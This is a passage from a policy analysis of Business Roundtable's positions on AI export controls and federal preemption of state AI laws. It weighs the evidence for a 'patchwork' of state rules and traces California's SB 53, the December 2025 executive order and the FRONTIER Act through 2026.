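The argument is harder to assess because these vague terms refer to different problems. In March 2025 Business Roundtable warned that authoritarian regimes could shape AI rules in ways that increase surveillance, which is a reason for American officials to help set international standards. In October it complained that "other countries" were creating "divergent regulatory environments", which describes the European Union at least as well as China. Faster permits for data centers would not solve either problem, though they could help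 against a competitor that builds power plants more quickly.

Some evidence supports the concern about China. *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, used European Union data on the world's largest corporate investors in research and found that the US lead in corporate research spending was narrowing as China gained ground. ITIF called on Congress to increase incentives for corporate research, which is close to what Business Roundtable recommends in *Powering America*. But research budgets in software, electronics and pharmaceuticals are only an indirect measure of who leads in AI, and they can't show whether lighter regulation would help.

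### Export controls

Under export controls, companies need a government license to sell certain goods and technologies abroad. In March 2025 Business Roundtable accepted that the government needs tools to protect its military and intelligence advantages, but it wanted companies to have more influence over new controls. It proposed a permanent advisory board of private-sector members with security clearances. Its members could hear the classified reasons for a control and tell officials what it would cost.

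It also asked the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to do the following before it imposed new controls on emerging technologies:

- identify the national security goal, then analyze the effects on business and competitiveness
- give notice and take public comments
- allow longer grace periods for companies to adjust
- press key allies to adopt comparable controls

Business Roundtable has held this view for years. In comments to the bureau during the first Trump administration, it asked for "a narrowly tailored approach".

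Critics of the existing licensing system want it to move faster and deny more licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wrote that licensing officials should not see themselves as "the voice of business" and should be more willing to deny licenses. Coonen (2023) told a House committee that the government was approving more than 91% of transfers of militarily useful technology to China. This suggests that refusals were rare, though that may be partly because companies don't apply for licenses they expect to be refused.

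Delay carries its own risk, because Chinese buyers could stock up on an AI chip if the bureau published a plan to restrict it and then spent months taking comments. Waiting for allies could take even longer. Harrell (2024) testified that the United States had restricted chipmaking equipment before Japan and the Netherlands did, and that it sometimes has to act first to bring allies along. Business Roundtable asked only that officials "advocate" matching controls, so its proposal would not necessarily stop the United States from acting first.

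Businesses reply that controls can hurt American companies without achieving much. If a foreign supplier can sell China a similar product, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the technology. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, similarly wrote in 2025 that current controls were holding back US companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". ITIF's 2026 findings don't settle the matter, because a shrinking American lead could mean either that the controls are failing or that the United States needs stricter ones.

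Companies also complain about the work the controls require. In a survey by USCBC, which represents American companies that do business with China, 75% cited difficulty with due diligence, meaning checks on customers and how they will use a product. The survey covered companies with an interest in selling to China and did not measure whether the controls worked.

USCBC's comments contain a stronger argument for consultation. They concern two interim final rules that the bureau issued in December 2024 and January 2025. Such rules can take effect before the agency considers comments. USCBC believed the rules mistakenly covered consumer-grade technology, the kind of error companies might have caught in advance.

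Business Roundtable's advisory board could catch some of these errors without alerting foreign buyers, because its members would review plans in secret. But members might work for the companies whose sales are at stake, so the board would need strict conflict-of-interest rules. Public comment is harder to reconcile with urgent controls, and Business Roundtable did not propose an exception for emergencies.

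## The case for overriding state AI laws

Federal agencies could grant many of Business Roundtable's AI requests on their own, but overriding state AI laws would generally take an act of Congress, and none has passed. Business Roundtable has also changed its request to override state laws more than any other.

### From privacy to AI

In its January 2022 AI recommendations, Business Roundtable did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws. The conflicting requirements it hoped to reduce were mainly between countries. But in its privacy framework, it had already proposed a national consumer privacy law that would displace every state and local rule on how organizations collect, use or share personal data.

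In exchange, the national law would have given consumers rights to see, correct and delete their data. State attorneys general could have enforced the law in federal court, but individuals could not have sued.

In March 2025 Business Roundtable called for federal AI legislation "with strong preemption" that would protect consumers and give businesses certainty. It argued that differing state privacy laws had already made it harder for companies to innovate and serve customers.

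By October, Business Roundtable had widened its request to "broad federal preemption" while offering less in return. It said preemption did not require a comprehensive AI law, and that the government could instead adopt "targeted guardrails, where appropriate" through a mix of legislation, regulation and executive action. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so Congress would still have to legislate. But it could pass a short law that did little except preempt state laws, leaving protections to agencies and presidents, who could later withdraw them.

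### What would remain of state law

In the October letter, Business Roundtable variously described the laws it wanted to displace as state laws "related to AI", "certain state regulations" that complicate AI development and use, and "AI-specific" state laws. These descriptions cover different sets of laws, and the last is the narrowest reading that still gives the request much effect.

If a retailer's hiring software unfairly rejected older people, a rejected applicant could still sue under a state ban on age discrimination, because the ban applies to all hiring and would survive the preemption of AI-specific laws. But preemption would override a state law that made employers test hiring software for bias every year. Without those tests, the applicant might never learn that they had grounds to sue.

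Insurance is a special case because states are its main regulators. Business Roundtable said a federal approach should "consider" existing state rules for particular industries and the need for guidance in fields like insurance. This falls short of an exemption and leaves open whether a state insurance department could keep its own AI rules. An exemption would better fit the association's general position that existing regulators should handle AI, since in insurance those regulators work for the states.

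### Testing the patchwork argument

Business Roundtable argues that the many AI bills states are considering result in laws that impose different duties. It says a company that sells one product nationwide has to meet all of these duties, which raises the company's costs. In its view, the higher costs slow the development and adoption of AI, even in states that have no AI laws.

For the first step of its case, Business Roundtable counted state AI bills, reporting more than 700 in 47 states by March 2025 and more than 1,100 in all 50 by October. But companies have to comply only with bills that pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that also wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is still a lot of new laws in a year, though the count doesn't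 show how many of them put duties on private companies.

Business Roundtable also seems to have overstated the growth. In October it said the 2025 count was nearly double the 2024 count. But in March, citing the same tracker, it had put the 2024 total at about 700, which would make the increase a little over 50%. The tracker may have revised its figures in between.

Differing duties are most serious when a company cannot obey two laws at once. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026. He said some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This problem is real, but it comes from online safety law. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. A company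 can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, though this costs more than following the loosest.

The case is weakest on the size of the extra compliance costs. Business Roundtable gave no figure for compliance costs in either letter and cited no study of them. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate that Broadband Breakfast noted rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so most of the figure doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance. The estimate also can't support the fourth step, that state laws slow adoption, because it assumes that preemption would speed adoption up.

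In October Business Roundtable said state laws had already "hindered widespread adoption" of AI, but offered no data. The claim is plausible for laws that force a company to redesign a product, but less so for laws that require it to publish a document it has already written.

Schruers argued that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult, and that the costs fall hardest on small businesses. The second claim is probably true of many fixed costs. States could exempt small firms, but Business Roundtable opposes exemptions based on size.

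### California's SB 53

In a footnote to its October letter, Business Roundtable named two California laws as examples of the state laws at issue. One was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. In the same letter, Business Roundtable asked for federal transparency requirements for frontier models, which overlap a good deal with those in SB 53.

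| Subject | SB 53 | Business Roundtable's federal request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers must publish one and follow it | Included |
| Report on each new model | Frontier developers must publish one at release | Included, as model cards |
| Risk assessments | Large frontier developers must publish summaries | Included in part, as evaluation disclosures |
| Serious safety incidents | Developers must report them to the state, normally within 15 days | Not mentioned |
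| Employees who report dangers | The law protects them from retaliation | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Not mentioned |

The two positions are consistent in principle, because a company can favor a rule and still want only one government to make it. If Congress enacted duties like California's and overrode the state versions, Business Roundtable would get both things it asked for.

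They are harder to reconcile if preemption comes first. California's binding duties would disappear, and the association asked the federal government only to "encourage" requirements in their place. It did not ask Congress to delay preemption until federal requirements were in force.

SB 53 is also a poor example of the harm done by a patchwork of state laws, because it covers very few companies and most Business Roundtable members would have no duties under it.

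The other law in the footnote, AB 2013, requires developers to post high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. Business Roundtable did not ask for a similar federal requirement, so it may object to the requirement itself as well as to a state imposing it.

### Objections to preemption

Opponents mainly fear that people will lose state protections while Congress delays, and Congress's record gives them good reason. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, listed one enacted federal law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones.

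Privacy is a fair example of what happens when states legislate separately, but it is an awkward precedent for Business Roundtable. In October 2025 the association was still asking for the comprehensive federal privacy law it had wanted for years. If Congress had barred state privacy laws while it worked on a national one, consumers would have had much less protection in the meantime.

Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. On June 16, 2026, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove preemption from a House AI proposal, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would keep them from responding while AI advanced quickly. At the December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, said of a proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a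 lifetime in AI." He called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress.

The usual reply is that one state's experiment affects people in other states. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so a strict rule on training in California affects users in Ohio. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the White House has called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" for this reason. This is a strong argument against state rules on how companies build models, but a much weaker one against rules on how they use them. Utah can regulate how a Utah employer uses hiring software without much effect on anyone in Ohio.

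Fiefia accepts part of this argument. Keith reported that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. His Utah bill doesn't fit that division very well, because it would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

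Civil rights groups are more concerned with how companies use AI. In a July 2026 letter to a House Democratic commission on AI, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other groups asked the commission to exclude any preemption language. They also wanted mandatory bias testing and a clear statutory basis for disparate impact liability, which can make a company responsible for a practice that hurts one group more than others, even if the company did not intend that effect. Business Roundtable would presumably reply that discrimination law already covers AI. It does, but bias testing would make violations much easier to find.

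Some critics object to the terms of preemption more than to the idea. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Under ordinary conflict preemption, federal law would then prevail over any state law that conflicted with it. But this would not help a company subject to two state laws that conflict only with each other.

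Schruers said the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." He and Butler might both accept a strong federal law, but they would still disagree about whether a state could go beyond it.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into the year's main tax and budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the moratorium would have replaced state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Business Roundtable lobbied for the bill as a whole, but that doesn't show whether it supported the moratorium.

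President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from a federal broadband program's funding for anything other than building networks. The order could not void a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges one case at a time. Business Roundtable lobbied on the order, but filers don't have to say in federal lobbying reports which side they took.

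Before the 2026 State of the Union address, Business Roundtable (2026) listed AI regulation among its central priorities, along with permitting and North American trade. It asked for a federal framework that would avoid a patchwork of state laws and include safeguards against fraud and impersonation.

### The White House framework

The December order also told White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress, which they released on March 20, 2026. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes which state laws the administration wanted Congress to override and which to leave alone.

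States could not regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when someone else used their models to break the law. Business Roundtable had urged the FTC to apply that last principle in the Rytr case. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own governments' use of AI.

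How Congress or the courts defined "unduly burden" could determine whether deployers would still have to follow a state's bias-testing law for hiring software. The administration also recommended regulatory sandboxes, industry-led standards, and reliance on existing regulators instead of a new AI rulemaking body, all of which Business Roundtable had requested.

Business Roundtable welcomed the framework the same day. Kristen Silverberg, then its president and chief operating officer, said a federal AI law that avoided a patchwork of state laws would give businesses the certainty they need to invest. She also offered to help pass "bipartisan AI legislation that strengthens public trust". Her statement was closer to the exchange the association had proposed in March 2025 than to its October request, because she spoke of a federal law rather than a collection of smaller measures.

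### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote the House bills that came closest to such an exchange. Their first attempt, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said this would preempt AB 2013 and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

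Safety groups attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum.

In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its duties grow with the developer's revenue and spending on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026):

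- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously.

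These duties go well beyond Business Roundtable's request, which did not include audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires a summary of training data, not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The bill would also leave state laws on how companies use AI in place.

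Like the June draft, it would therefore do little for deployers. Few developers would stand to gain, and those that did would take on new federal duties in exchange.

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The patchwork argument also drew Democratic support. Scott Peters of California, who cosponsored the bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty separate sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

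### The move to a floor

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that uses floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. California could keep any part of SB 53 that was stricter than federal law, and much of the patchwork of state laws would remain.

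Congress may take up a different bill instead of the revised one. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead them, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers.

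Trahan had not released the full text of the floor version by November 29. Its wording will matter if, for example, a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than federal law but requires no audits. A court or agency would have to decide whether that state law was "more protective" as a whole or only in part, and until then developers would probably have to follow both sets of rules.
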